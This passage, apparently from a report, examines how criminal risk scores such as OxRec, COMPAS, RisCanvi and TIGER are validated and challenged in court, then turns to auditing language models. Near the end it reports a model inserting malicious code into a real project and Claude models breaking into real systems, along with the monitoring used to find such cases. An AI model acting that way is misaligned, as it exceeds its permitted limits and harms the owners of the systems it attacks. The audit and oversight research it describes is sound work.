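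On 16 February an MP asked whether anyone was known to have unjustly received a harsher punishment because of the tool. The state secretary answered no on 4 March and referred to the February letter (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris*). But the ministry had explained in that letter that nobody can reconstruct what an officer would have advised with a correct score, so the answer is very weak evidence that no one was harmed. The government promised parliament an update in the autumn of 2026.

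### Yearly checks on a federal tool

OxRec went seven years without a check partly because no rule set a date for one. By contrast, the US First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department to review and revalidate PATTERN every year. The Bureau of Prisons uses PATTERN to help decide which federal prisoners can turn credits for taking part in programmes into an earlier release.

The review published in December 2021 found that the tool overpredicted general reoffending by many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners and underpredicted violent reoffending by some prisoners of colour. NPR reported that about 14,000 prisoners had been in the wrong risk category. The bureau moved to a corrected version, PATTERN 1.3.

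A yearly revalidation can still miss errors like these if it concentrates on the AUC. Suppose the software wrongly adds two points to every man's score for violence. The ranking stays the same, and so does the AUC, but every man who should have had 30 or 31 points now reaches the bureau's threshold of 32 and is classified as high risk. To find the mistake, a reviewer has to recalculate individual scores from the original records and compare them with the ones in use. Researchers who calculate their own scores from a clean dataset test the formula instead, as the Dutch validation did.

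### Reconstructing COMPAS from outside

An outsider cannot compare code with a formula when both are trade secrets. In a 2020 article in the Harvard Data Science Review, Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker instead tried to work backwards from the scores in the Broward County data, starting with the role of age.

In Northpointe's published outline of the violence scale, the score falls in proportion to current age and age at first arrest, and rises with the other inputs. For someone arrested for the first time, the two ages are the same. If this person also has no history of violence or other problems, only age affects the score. The lowest scores at each age should therefore lie on a straight line. Rudin and colleagues found that they followed a curve, which suggested that COMPAS did not use age the way its maker had described.

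They then subtracted the estimated effect of age from the scores and checked whether race helped explain the remainder. They concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. This challenges ProPublica's regression, which sorted defendants into three broad age groups. If Black defendants were younger than white defendants within the same group, part of the effect of age would have looked like an effect of race.

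The finding does not affect ProPublica's error rates, which require no assumption about the formula. Rudin and colleagues showed that a model using only age would have a similar disparity in its errors. They argued that critics should demand transparency before arguing about fairness, because outsiders' wrong guesses about a secret model had gone uncorrected for years.

Two of the company's researchers, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replied in the same journal that COMPAS was not a black box and that the article had misdescribed it. Their reply has some merit as a criticism of the reconstruction, because the Broward file lacks several of the inputs. For example, the violence scale includes problems with work and education, which are likely to vary with age. If few young defendants score zero on that item, the lowest scores could follow a curve even though the formula is linear. But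 this uncertainty exists only because the weights are secret.

### When equally accurate formulas disagree

Checking that software follows its formula does not show that the formula was the only reasonable choice. Researchers usually find many models that predict about equally well but may give different predictions for the same person. This is called model multiplicity. It matters in court because a defendant could be high risk under one model and low risk under another, with no difference in accuracy to justify choosing either.

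*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) measured the problem for RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. RisCanvi combines 43 facts about a prisoner into a risk level, which staff consider when they advise on parole and prison conditions. In 2024, an outside audit by the company Dribia found that RisCanvi missed many reoffenders and that its false positive rates differed significantly between Spanish nationals and foreigners. The auditors recommended replacing RisCanvi with CatBoost, a more complex method that combines many decision trees.

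Singh and Castillo built a dataset of 17,542 releases, about 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's own training data. They used it to fit simple point scores under the rule that progress in rehabilitation can never raise a person's score. RisCanvi does not guarantee this. They then found 78 models whose error rates were within one percentage point of the best model's and whose disparities between groups were similarly small.

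Two of these models picked at random gave a randomly chosen prisoner the same label 91% of the time. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of prisoners. For the rest, the label depended on the model, and the two figures together imply that a typical split was about 64 models against 14.

That is far more agreement than equal accuracy guarantees. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r × (K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread evenly over everyone, which gives a lower limit on average agreement:

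agreement ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

Here μ is the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and δ is the part of μ after the decimal point. With 78 models that are each wrong 35% of the time, μ is 27.3 and the limit is 54%. The Catalan models agreed much more because they mostly made mistakes about the same people, even though their weights differed considerably. They disagreed mainly about prisoners whose scores were close to the threshold.

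Earlier studies found more severe multiplicity, including in the COMPAS data. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have excluded many of the models that would have disagreed. Their search also did not cover every possible model, so a model it missed might give a different label to some of the prisoners on whom all 78 agreed.

As a remedy, they propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces, so that a person counts as high risk only if all the models agree. They base this on the legal principle of deciding doubtful cases in the defendant's favour, and describe it as a built-in appeal for people who lack the means to find a more favourable model themselves. They tested it on 1,881 people released in 2019, 29% of whom returned to prison for a new crime within five years.

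| Method | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | Largest gap in false positive rates between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 5% | 84% | 7.5 points |
| CatBoost | 63.6% | 47% | 12% | 11.4 points |
| One simple point score (average of ten) | 64.6% | 43% | 17% | 2.5 points |
| Lowest score from 78 models | 71.2% | 28% | 31% | 0.5 points |

RisCanvi's accuracy is unimpressive, since marking everyone low risk would be right 71% of the time. Compared with a single point score, the lowest-score rule wrongly flags about 200 fewer people but misses about 77 more reoffenders. That trade-off is reasonable for anyone who considers needless imprisonment a serious harm.

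RisCanvi, the tool now in use, wrongly labelled about 70 of these people high risk, while the new rule would wrongly label about 370. A prisoner who will not reoffend is therefore much less likely to be mislabelled by RisCanvi, although it is bad at finding reoffenders. The new rule is lenient only compared with the other replacements.

Some of the rule's advantage may also come from the training data. For releases between 2015 and 2018, the researchers included people who had already reoffended but left out those who hadn't, because their five years were not yet over. ProPublica's Broward file had the same imbalance by accident, but these researchers introduced it deliberately and kept it out of the test data. It raised the share of reoffenders in the training data to about 55%, nearly twice the share in the test data. Models trained this way will tend to predict too much reoffending, and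 taking the lowest of 78 scores pushes the predictions back down. Raising the threshold of a single model might produce much of the same gain, but it would not solve the problem of arbitrariness, because someone would still have to choose the model.

### Facts that a prisoner can see but not correct

If a person's file contains errors, all 78 models would score that person wrongly. Catalan prisons are supposed to update each prisoner's RisCanvi answers every six months, but Singh and Castillo found longer gaps for most prisoners. Someone who has completed a course or stopped using drugs may therefore have an outdated score until the next update. A correction by staff may not be enough either. Singh and Castillo cite press reports that prosecutors opposed parole by quoting high RisCanvi scores that staff had already lowered, with reasons given.

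The best-known input error concerns Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York whose case the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described in the Washington Monthly in 2017. A parole board turned him down in 2016 despite a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, after COMPAS had rated him high risk. Rodríguez went through the completed questionnaire and found that the evaluator had wrongly answered yes to a question about notable disciplinary problems, although Rodríguez had not had any for years.

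He could see the wrong answer but not how much it had added to his score, because the weights were secret. He therefore could not show that the mistake mattered, and his attempts to have it corrected failed. The board released him the following year.

With a published formula, calculating the effect of a wrong input takes a minute. If a Dutch probation officer wrongly records drug misuse for someone whose true OxRec risk of general reoffending is 28%, the weight of 0.571 raises the result to about 44% and moves the person from the low to the medium category. The person's lawyer could show the judge both numbers, but would have to calculate them from the published study, because the probation service's software does not show even its own officers how much each answer contributed. Before the service corrected the code, the lawyer's figure would not have matched the one in the report.

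## Court challenges and legal rules on risk scores

A person who finds a mistake in a risk score, or distrusts the tool itself, can go to court. The best-known challenge is the appeal of Eric Loomis, who received six years in prison and five years of supervision. He asked for a new sentencing hearing because the judge had considered his COMPAS scores.

### Three arguments against a secret score

Loomis argued that the scores violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, in three ways. He could not check their accuracy because Northpointe kept the calculation secret. They described groups of offenders, but he had a right to be sentenced as an individual. They also took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in July 2016.

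On accuracy, Loomis relied on earlier rulings that a court may not base a sentence on a report it withholds from the defendant. The court replied that he and the judge had seen the same report. The report listed 21 questions with their answers, including his 12 earlier arrests, so he could have corrected any wrong answers. This reply only partly answers him, because a defendant who can confirm the number of arrests still doesn't know how much they added to the score or whether they should have added that much. Rodríguez could also see the wrong answer in his questionnaire, but that helped him little without the weights.

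On the second argument, the court agreed that a sentence determined by a group-based score would raise a due process problem. It saw no such problem if the judge weighed the score alongside other facts and was free to disagree with it.

The argument about sex showed how little the parties and the court knew about COMPAS. Loomis said that the tool treated being male as a risk factor. The state said that it scored men and women the same way and then compared each person with a norm group of their own sex. The court didn't decide who was right. It held that taking sex into account makes scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on his sex.

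The court also concluded that the trial judge had given COMPAS "little or no weight", largely because the judge later said the sentence would have been the same without it. The judge's statement is weak evidence, since people are poor at detecting what influenced them, and the judge had named the risk assessment as a reason for refusing probation. But Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. Given that concession, even proof that the tool was inaccurate might not have reduced Loomis's sentence.

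Loomis then appealed to the US Supreme Court. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Brief in Opposition* (2017) presented the case as one about a judge who considers a risk assessment but does not base the sentence on it. The Court declined to hear the appeal.

### Warnings that give no numbers

The Wisconsin court restricted how judges use COMPAS. Judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and a score may not be the determining factor in whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. Judges must also give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. Yet the court allowed them to use scores to divert low-risk people who would otherwise go to prison. This is hard to reconcile with the first rule, because a judge who diverts one of two people heading for prison on the basis of a low score has used the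 score to decide which of them goes.

Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must now carry a written warning that covers five points:

- The company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and cannot pick out a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
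- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and updating as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS to help corrections departments decide on treatment, supervision and parole, and did not design it for sentencing.

A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), objects that the warning encourages scepticism without indicating how far judges should discount a score. The warning does not name the studies that criticise the tools or show how serious their criticisms are. Judges also face pressure to use the tools, and may anchor on a number even when they know it is unreliable. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, also argues that the court misapplied precedent and offered only warning labels.

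The problem is worse than the Harvard comment suggests, because the evidence on race does not imply any single discount to a score. Suppose a judge reads the warning and then sees a score of 8 for a Black defendant. ProPublica's false positive rates might lead the judge to treat the 8 as a lower score. But Black and white defendants with high scores in Broward were rearrested at similar rates, which suggests that a judge who wants to predict arrests should not discount the score. A judge who knows both findings still has to decide which one matters for the sentence.

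Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. An appeal court can check whether a judge respected that distinction only through what the judge chooses to say. Justice Abrahamson wanted trial judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She admitted that her own court had not understood COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," but it had refused, without explanation, to accept a brief from Northpointe.

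### Indiana treats the tools as reliable

The Indiana Supreme Court was more accepting of risk scores in *Malenchik v. State* (2010). Anthony Malenchik had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted being a habitual offender. The trial judge mentioned his high scores on the LSI-R and on SASSI, a screening test for substance dependence, and then sentenced him to six years, with two suspended.

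The court upheld the sentence because other evidence independently supported it. It encouraged judges to use such scores when deciding how a person should serve a sentence, but said that a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance. This rule can also disadvantage defendants. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010) summarises a same-day ruling on a defendant who complained that the trial court had not treated a relatively low LSI-R score as mitigating.

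The length of a sentence is hard to separate from the way someone serves it. *Malenchik* lets judges consult scores when deciding whether to suspend part of a sentence. If a judge suspends two years of a six-year term because of a score, the person spends less time in prison, even though the official sentence is still six years.

Malenchik also argued that the tests would not meet Indiana's standard for scientific evidence. The court answered that the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. Due process still forbids sentencing on unreliable information, but the court found the tests reliable enough. It cited several favourable studies of the LSI-R and one critical study from Pennsylvania, which it did not discuss. The court took its figures for SASSI's accuracy, above 90% in most groups, from the test's own manual.

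The large independent studies in the 2022 review by Fazel, Burghart and colleagues are less favourable to the LSI-R than the ruling implies. The ruling also approved "other similar instruments" that probation departments used. At the time, Indiana was preparing to expand its own Risk Assessment System, for which the 2022 review found no eligible validation study.

The probation department did not give defence lawyers the scoring sheets before sentencing. The court thought it was enough that defendants saw the results and could present contrary evidence or challenge how the test was carried out. But the LSI-R includes subjective ratings, such as whether a person has "some room for improvement" in part of their life, and these are difficult to dispute without seeing them.

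### Canada requires its prison service to check

Jeffrey Ewert had more success in Canada by relying on a different kind of law. He is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and had spent more than 30 years in federal prisons. He challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending, because their developers had built and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. According to Matychuk's *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*, the results can affect a prisoner's security classification, parole hearings and eligibility for escorted absences.

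In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the Supreme Court of Canada's nine judges held that the prison service had broken a statute requiring it to "take all reasonable steps" to keep its information about offenders as accurate as possible. The majority decided that a test score is information about an offender, so the duty includes checking that the test works. The service had long known of concerns that its tests were culturally biased and could have researched them, but it did nothing and kept using the tests on Indigenous prisoners.

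Ewert won his statutory claim without showing that any of his scores was wrong, because research on whether the tools were accurate for Indigenous prisoners was missing. His constitutional claims required more proof, so the lack of research hurt them, and the court rejected them unanimously. To show that the practice was arbitrary, he had to prove that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to the government's aims. For his equality claim, he had no evidence that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk or led to harsher treatment.

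The two dissenting judges read the statute more narrowly. They thought it required accurate records of facts such as age, convictions and test results, so the service would comply if it copied a score correctly into the file, even if the test was poor. Their reading fits the next part of the law, which lets prisoners request corrections to their files. But the majority's reading fits the purpose of the duty better, since an accurate record of a meaningless score doesn't help anyone make a sound decision.

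The Supreme Court of Canada's only remedy was a declaration that the service had breached its duty. Ewert, the prisoner in the case, recounts in *Cookie-Cutter Corrections* that a lower court had earlier issued an interim order barring the service from using the tools on Indigenous prisoners, but the appeal court overturned that order. The Supreme Court's *Case in Brief* (2018) says that prison authorities must show that their tools are effective for Indigenous inmates. That is a little stronger than the judgment, which requires reasonable steps to check accuracy but not every possible step.

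### Who loses when nobody knows

These cases came out differently partly because the courts asked different people for proof.

| Case | What someone had to show | Who lost |
|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | The defendant had to show that the judge relied on an improper factor | The defendant, although Wisconsin had no validation study of its own |
| *Malenchik* | The defendant had to give reasons to discount tools that the court accepted as reliable | The defendant |
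| *Ewert*, under the statute | The prisoner had to show that the service had not taken reasonable steps to check its tools | The prison service |
| *Ewert*, under the constitution | The prisoner had to show that using the tools was irrational or discriminatory | The prisoner |

Ewert still carried the burden of proof under the statute, but he only had to prove that the service had failed to act. A prisoner can do that with correspondence and policies, but rarely has the follow-up data needed to prove that a tool is inaccurate for a whole group.

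Suppose a tool gives members of a group a 40% risk of reoffending, but only 30% of them reoffend. A study would need to follow about 180 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the error at the usual level of statistical significance. A prison service can get that many files from its own records, but a prisoner has only one, and whether or not that person reoffends, the outcome is consistent with a risk of either 30% or 40%.

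Placing the burden on the agency gives it a reason to test its tool. When the burden is on the defendant, an agency that never tests its tool is in a stronger legal position than one that tests it and publishes a disappointing result.

### Laws that demand openness or validation

A 2019 Idaho law lets the public inspect the data and records that developers use to build or validate pretrial tools. Defendants can review the calculations behind their own scores, and nobody can use trade secrecy to block disclosure in a criminal case. Rodríguez needed this kind of access, although Idaho's law covers pretrial tools and his score was for parole.

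An older Idaho law, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited, requires presentence reports for many offenders to give current reoffending rates for people at low, moderate and high risk. A judge learns much more from these rates than from Wisconsin's warning. If the rate for the moderate category is 35%, for example, the judge at least knows how often people rated moderate have reoffended.

Ohio requires its corrections department to choose a single "validated" tool, but such a requirement can be easy to meet. By 2022, only the tool's developers had validated it. A stricter law would specify who must test a tool, on which population and how often, and what happens if it performs poorly. The First Step Act sets some of these requirements for federal prisons through its yearly review of PATTERN.

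Without a law like Idaho's, a litigant has to win access in court. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts too often deny defendants the source code of software that produced evidence against them. She doubts that the government will fix this soon and turns to remedies such as impact statements and protection for corporate whistleblowers.

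Some litigants do get access. In *Flores v. Stanford*, people imprisoned since they were minors sued New York's parole board. In 2021 a federal court ordered Northpointe to give COMPAS data to their expert, Cynthia Rudin, the computer scientist who had tried to reconstruct the formula from Broward's records. Such access usually comes with a confidentiality order, so one group of prisoners may learn how the tool works while other defendants and researchers still cannot.

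### When a score becomes the decision

The American rulings depend on the idea that a judge makes the decision and the score only informs it. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court listed Louisiana among the states that allowed risk tools at sentencing without requiring them. Louisiana has since abandoned that idea in parole cases. Under a law passed in 2024, prisoners otherwise eligible for parole can get a hearing only if a tool called TIGER rates them low risk.

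Researchers at Louisiana State University developed the risk score TIGER to help match prisoners with rehabilitation programmes. It relies heavily on facts from before prison, such as work history and age at first arrest. In 2025 ProPublica and Verite News reported the case of Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who lost his chance of parole because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. He had taken part in rehabilitation programmes, but they could not lower his score. Nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners had moderate or high ratings.

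A parole board that saw the same score could also have considered Alexander's age and eyesight. When the score is a condition for a hearing, anyone who misses the cutoff is denied one regardless of such facts, and a small scoring error near the cutoff can change the outcome. Wisconsin's court had warned that a determinative score would raise due process problems at sentencing. That warning does not easily apply to parole, where American prisoners generally have weaker due process rights than defendants have at sentencing.

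Under EU law, a score can count as a decision even if a person acts on it. The leading case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led to the refusal of a loan. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no effective way to get an explanation, because the lender did not know how the score worked and the agency could say it had not made a decision.

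The same test could be a problem for OxRec. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* reports interviews with five Dutch probation officers, some of whom said that the score counted as much as their own assessment and sometimes settled doubtful cases. An earlier university study had found that the score and criminal history had the most influence on officers' final judgments, but not that the score was decisive. Officers only advise the judge, who makes the final decision, so OxRec is further from the outcome than SCHUFA's score was. Five interviews are not much evidence, but a court would need evidence of this kind, because the SCHUFA test depends on how people use a score in practice, whatever the manual says.

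### The right to an explanation

In a second European case, a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

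Rodríguez would have learned from such an explanation what his score would have been if the evaluator had answered the disputed question correctly. But the explanation would not have shown that the tool was valid, because a company could accurately explain how an answer changes a score even if the score predicted nothing.

A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person being scored may see. In *Loomis*, by contrast, nobody outside the company, including the judges, looked at the secret calculation.

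Both rulings concern private credit checks under the GDPR. A separate directive applies instead of the GDPR when authorities process data to prosecute crimes or carry out sentences, and its right of access does not expressly include information about the logic behind an automated decision. The Dutch inspectorate nevertheless applied the GDPR when it faulted the probation service for not carrying out privacy assessments. The rights of someone with a risk score in Europe may therefore depend on which law governs the agency that used it.

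### Is a simple formula AI?

Under the EU's AI Act, systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess someone's risk of offending count as high-risk. According to the Dutch inspectorate, these systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure, so regulators will have to decide whether an AUC of 0.68 is good enough.

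The Act bans tools that predict crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The inspectorate wrote that OxRec meets the definition of a banned system at first sight, and avoids the ban only because a probation officer makes the final risk assessment. This gives agencies a strong legal reason to keep a person involved, but a person who routinely copies the score would offer little protection.

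Because OxRec was already in use, the probation service has until 2 August 2030 to meet most of the requirements, according to the inspectorate. The original deadline for new high-risk systems was August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to December 2027 at the latest. The duty to train staff to use AI responsibly already applied when the inspectors wrote their report.

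The probation service did not prepare for any of this because it did not think OxRec was AI, arguing that the tool does not keep learning while in use. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, agree with the inspectorate that this objection fails. Under the Act, an AI system "may" adapt after deployment but does not have to, and most machine learning systems in use do not adapt.

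The harder question is whether OxRec can "infer" how to produce its output, as the definition requires. The inspectorate says it can, because an algorithm learned the weights from Swedish prisoners' records. The opposing argument is that people chose the variables and the structure of the formula, and the algorithm only estimated the weights. A neural network can also learn groupings that no one specified, such as young people with many convictions.

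Bijlsma and colleagues find no sharp line between traditional statistics and machine learning. Naive Bayes, a method common in spam filters, only estimates weights within a fixed structure, as a traditional statistical model does, yet computer scientists call it machine learning. The European Commission favours a broad definition of AI in its guidelines, but these are not binding, and the Court of Justice will ultimately decide.

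They also doubt the inspectorate's conclusion that the three tools for sexual offenders are not AI. The inspectors reasoned that people had devised the scoring rules, but the rules also came from statistical research, and the exception for human-made rules seems to be meant for software that sorts or filters a database. Some tools can also be filled in on paper. Because a paper form is not a "machine-based system", the same questions and weights could fall outside the Act if an officer added up the points by hand.

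Bijlsma and colleagues leave open how broadly the AI Act should define AI. A broad definition could turn the Act into a law on statistics, with unintended effects on schools, banks and hospitals. This problem is partly contained because the strict requirements apply only to high-risk uses, and many everyday uses of statistics are not on the Act's high-risk list. A narrow definition seems the more serious problem, because it could exclude tools that affect people's liberty, in a field that the Act expressly lists as high-risk. Most criminal risk tools are simple formulas, so a definition that excluded them would leave this part of the Act with little to regulate.

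### Why few cases test validity

Lawsuits produce evidence about institutions that a validation study based on scores and arrests would miss. *Loomis* showed that a prosecutor had cited the scores as a reason for the sentence, although the report said they were not meant for that. *Malenchik* showed that defence lawyers did not get the scoring sheets. Ewert's case established that the prison service had known about a possible problem for years and had not looked into it. Such evidence matters to anyone deciding whether an agency can be trusted to run a tool.

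Courts rarely ask whether the tool predicts well. At sentencing, they usually don't apply the evidence rules that would require a party to defend a scientific method. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed studies for and against COMPAS, but said it was "not in a position to evaluate" their reliability. Appeal courts can also avoid the question if they find other reasons for the sentence, as they did for both Loomis and Malenchik. A judge who jails a high-scoring defendant can usually point to such reasons, including the crime and the criminal record.

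Cost and delay also discourage people from challenging risk scores. Ewert won after eighteen years of litigation, by Matychuk's count. Few defendants could pay for a statistician, let alone wait that long, and someone serving a two-year sentence would be free before the appeal was over.

Challenges are more likely to succeed when many people sue together over decisions that an agency will keep making. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, disabled adults in Idaho challenged the formula the state used to set their care budgets. The state had refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The court ordered disclosure, and the plaintiffs' experts found that the state had discarded most of the records it had collected to build the formula. In 2016 the judge ruled that the system violated due process. Because the formula had determined the budgets, the state could not argue that it would have set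 the same amounts without it.

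## Auditing general-purpose AI models that make or advise on decisions

Unlike a risk score, a general-purpose language model can read a whole case file and write a recommendation in prose, so it has no short formula that a court could demand. Probation officers in England and Wales already use a language model to search case notes, according to McClory-Tiarks and colleagues. The search finds relevant notes even when the wording or spelling differs, but if it misses one, the officer may never learn that the note exists. In 2025 the government's Independent Sentencing Review proposed going further and using AI tools to assess whether a person is suitable for a community sentence.

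### Decisions without a recorded outcome

When records show what happened afterward, an auditor can validate a language model on old files much as researchers validated COMPAS, and label bias and selective labels cause the same problems. If the model writes advice instead of a probability, someone also has to sort phrases like "release with close supervision" into categories before counting errors.

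Many decisions cannot be checked against later events, which don't show whether a six-year sentence was deserved or whether a rejected job applicant would have done well. Auditors can instead measure how often a model agrees with officials, but this rewards a model for copying officials' mistakes. If officials wrongly refuse 10% of benefit claims and decide the rest correctly, a model that is always right agrees with them 90% of the time, while one that repeats all their errors agrees 100% of the time.

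Buyers may also look at benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. Of the benchmarks that defined their subject, 48% used a contested definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% had any evidence of construct validity.

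Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. A score of 80% on 500 questions has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a model that scores 82% may be no better. The review's percentages are also approximate, because its experts agreed only moderately when two of them assessed the same benchmark.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that researchers rarely check benchmark scores against the results of real use. This gap is similar to the one between arrests and crime, but wider, because a validation study of a risk score at least follows real defendants, while a test made of legal exam questions involves none. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), which audits ten influential benchmarks, makes the related objection that testing a model by itself cannot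 establish how a deployed system behaves. In a probation office, that system would include the agency's instructions, the search that selects case notes, and the officer who reads the result.

Benchmark questions can also leak into training data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) concludes that scores are still informative but need further auditing before anyone relies on them. Language models can do some of this auditing. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu et al., 2026) used them to look for broken tasks and faulty scoring. In one scientific benchmark, they found 12 faults that its makers then confirmed, including some that made tasks impossible to solve. Checking 50 complex tasks in another benchmark cost less than $15. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) applied a similar method to 168 benchmarks. Such audits can help correct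 a benchmark, but they cannot show that a model that scores well on it will give good advice about a prisoner.

### What an auditor needs besides answers

The Dutch inspectors found OxRec's faults by comparing its code with a published formula. A language model has billions of weights, none of which corresponds to a question on a form, and there is no specification of what each should be. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models, have tried to work out the equivalent of the formula, but a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. In December 2026 Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had moved away from that goal towards safety work with quicker results. Google DeepMind's team had already given up what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda,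 Engels and colleagues, 2025) calls "ambitious reverse-engineering".

Partial methods are still useful. Anthropic monitors its models with tools that translate some internal activity into text, though its researchers do not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Such tools are increasingly needed because newer models write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

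Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to do more than send a model questions and read its answers. They say auditors also need access to the model's weights and internal activity, and to documents about its training and the developer's own tests. For a model that advises on decisions, an auditor would also need the agency's exact instructions to the model, the files the agency gave it, and a log of which version answered each request.

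An investigation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, shows what auditors can do with partial access. In July 2026 the institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise when the model tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) had full transcripts and the model's complete written reasoning, so they could replay the incident in simulation with altered details. They suspected that training had favoured finishing tasks over respecting limits, but they could not confirm this because they had no information about the training.

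It also matters who selects the records, because an auditor who receives only those a company has picked out will miss whatever the company missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. While assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, Anthropic discovered a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth case. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

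### Changing one detail and asking again

An auditor who can run a model can test it for discrimination without waiting for outcomes. The auditor can change only the name on a file, run the model again, and see directly whether the name affects the output.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested how language models screen résumés. In simple set-ups, an instruction to avoid bias appeared to remove it. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture and a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. An earlier study by Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found the reverse. The three models they tested, which rank résumés by similarity to a job description, favoured names associated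 with white people in 85% of comparisons. The two studies used different kinds of model, so both results may be right, but an employer could not infer from either how its own system behaves.

Tests on criminal cases have been less realistic. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave models a defendant's words in either African American English or standard American English, with no evidence about the crime. The models convicted 69% of speakers of African American English and 62% of the others. No court would decide a case without evidence, and the models, up to GPT-4, are now old. But the experiment shows that removing names and race from a file would not be enough to prevent this bias, because the way a person talks can reveal their background.

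Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. Some versions made the defendant more sympathetic, and others changed which side the precedent favored. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the sympathetic details, whereas the judges did the opposite. An altered-case test can show such a difference, but people who disagree about what judges should do will disagree about which result is better.

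These tests can detect small effects because they compare each file with an altered copy of itself. Suppose an auditor runs 2,000 bail files twice, first with a typically Black name and then with a typically white one, and the recommendation changes in 100 of them. In 70 the model recommends detention only under the Black name, and in 30 only under the white name. The detention rates differ by just two percentage points, but if names had no effect, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. If the auditor instead compared 2,000 Black defendants with 2,000 white defendants and found detention rates of 32% and 30%, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six.

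The view that capable models are easier to audit than people rests on the ability to test them repeatedly on altered cases. An auditor could give a language model more of these in an afternoon than a judge hears in a career. A judge cannot hear the same case twice as if for the first time, so Rambachan and Ludwig needed a huge number of real cases, and assumptions about judges' aims, to look for prediction mistakes in New York. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect, provided the law requires companies to keep the right records and open them to examination.

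A language model is easier to audit than a secret formula only for someone who can run the agency's version with the agency's instructions. Rerunning COMPAS on altered questionnaires would have been easier than rerunning a language model, since the same answers always give the same score, but its maker controlled the software.

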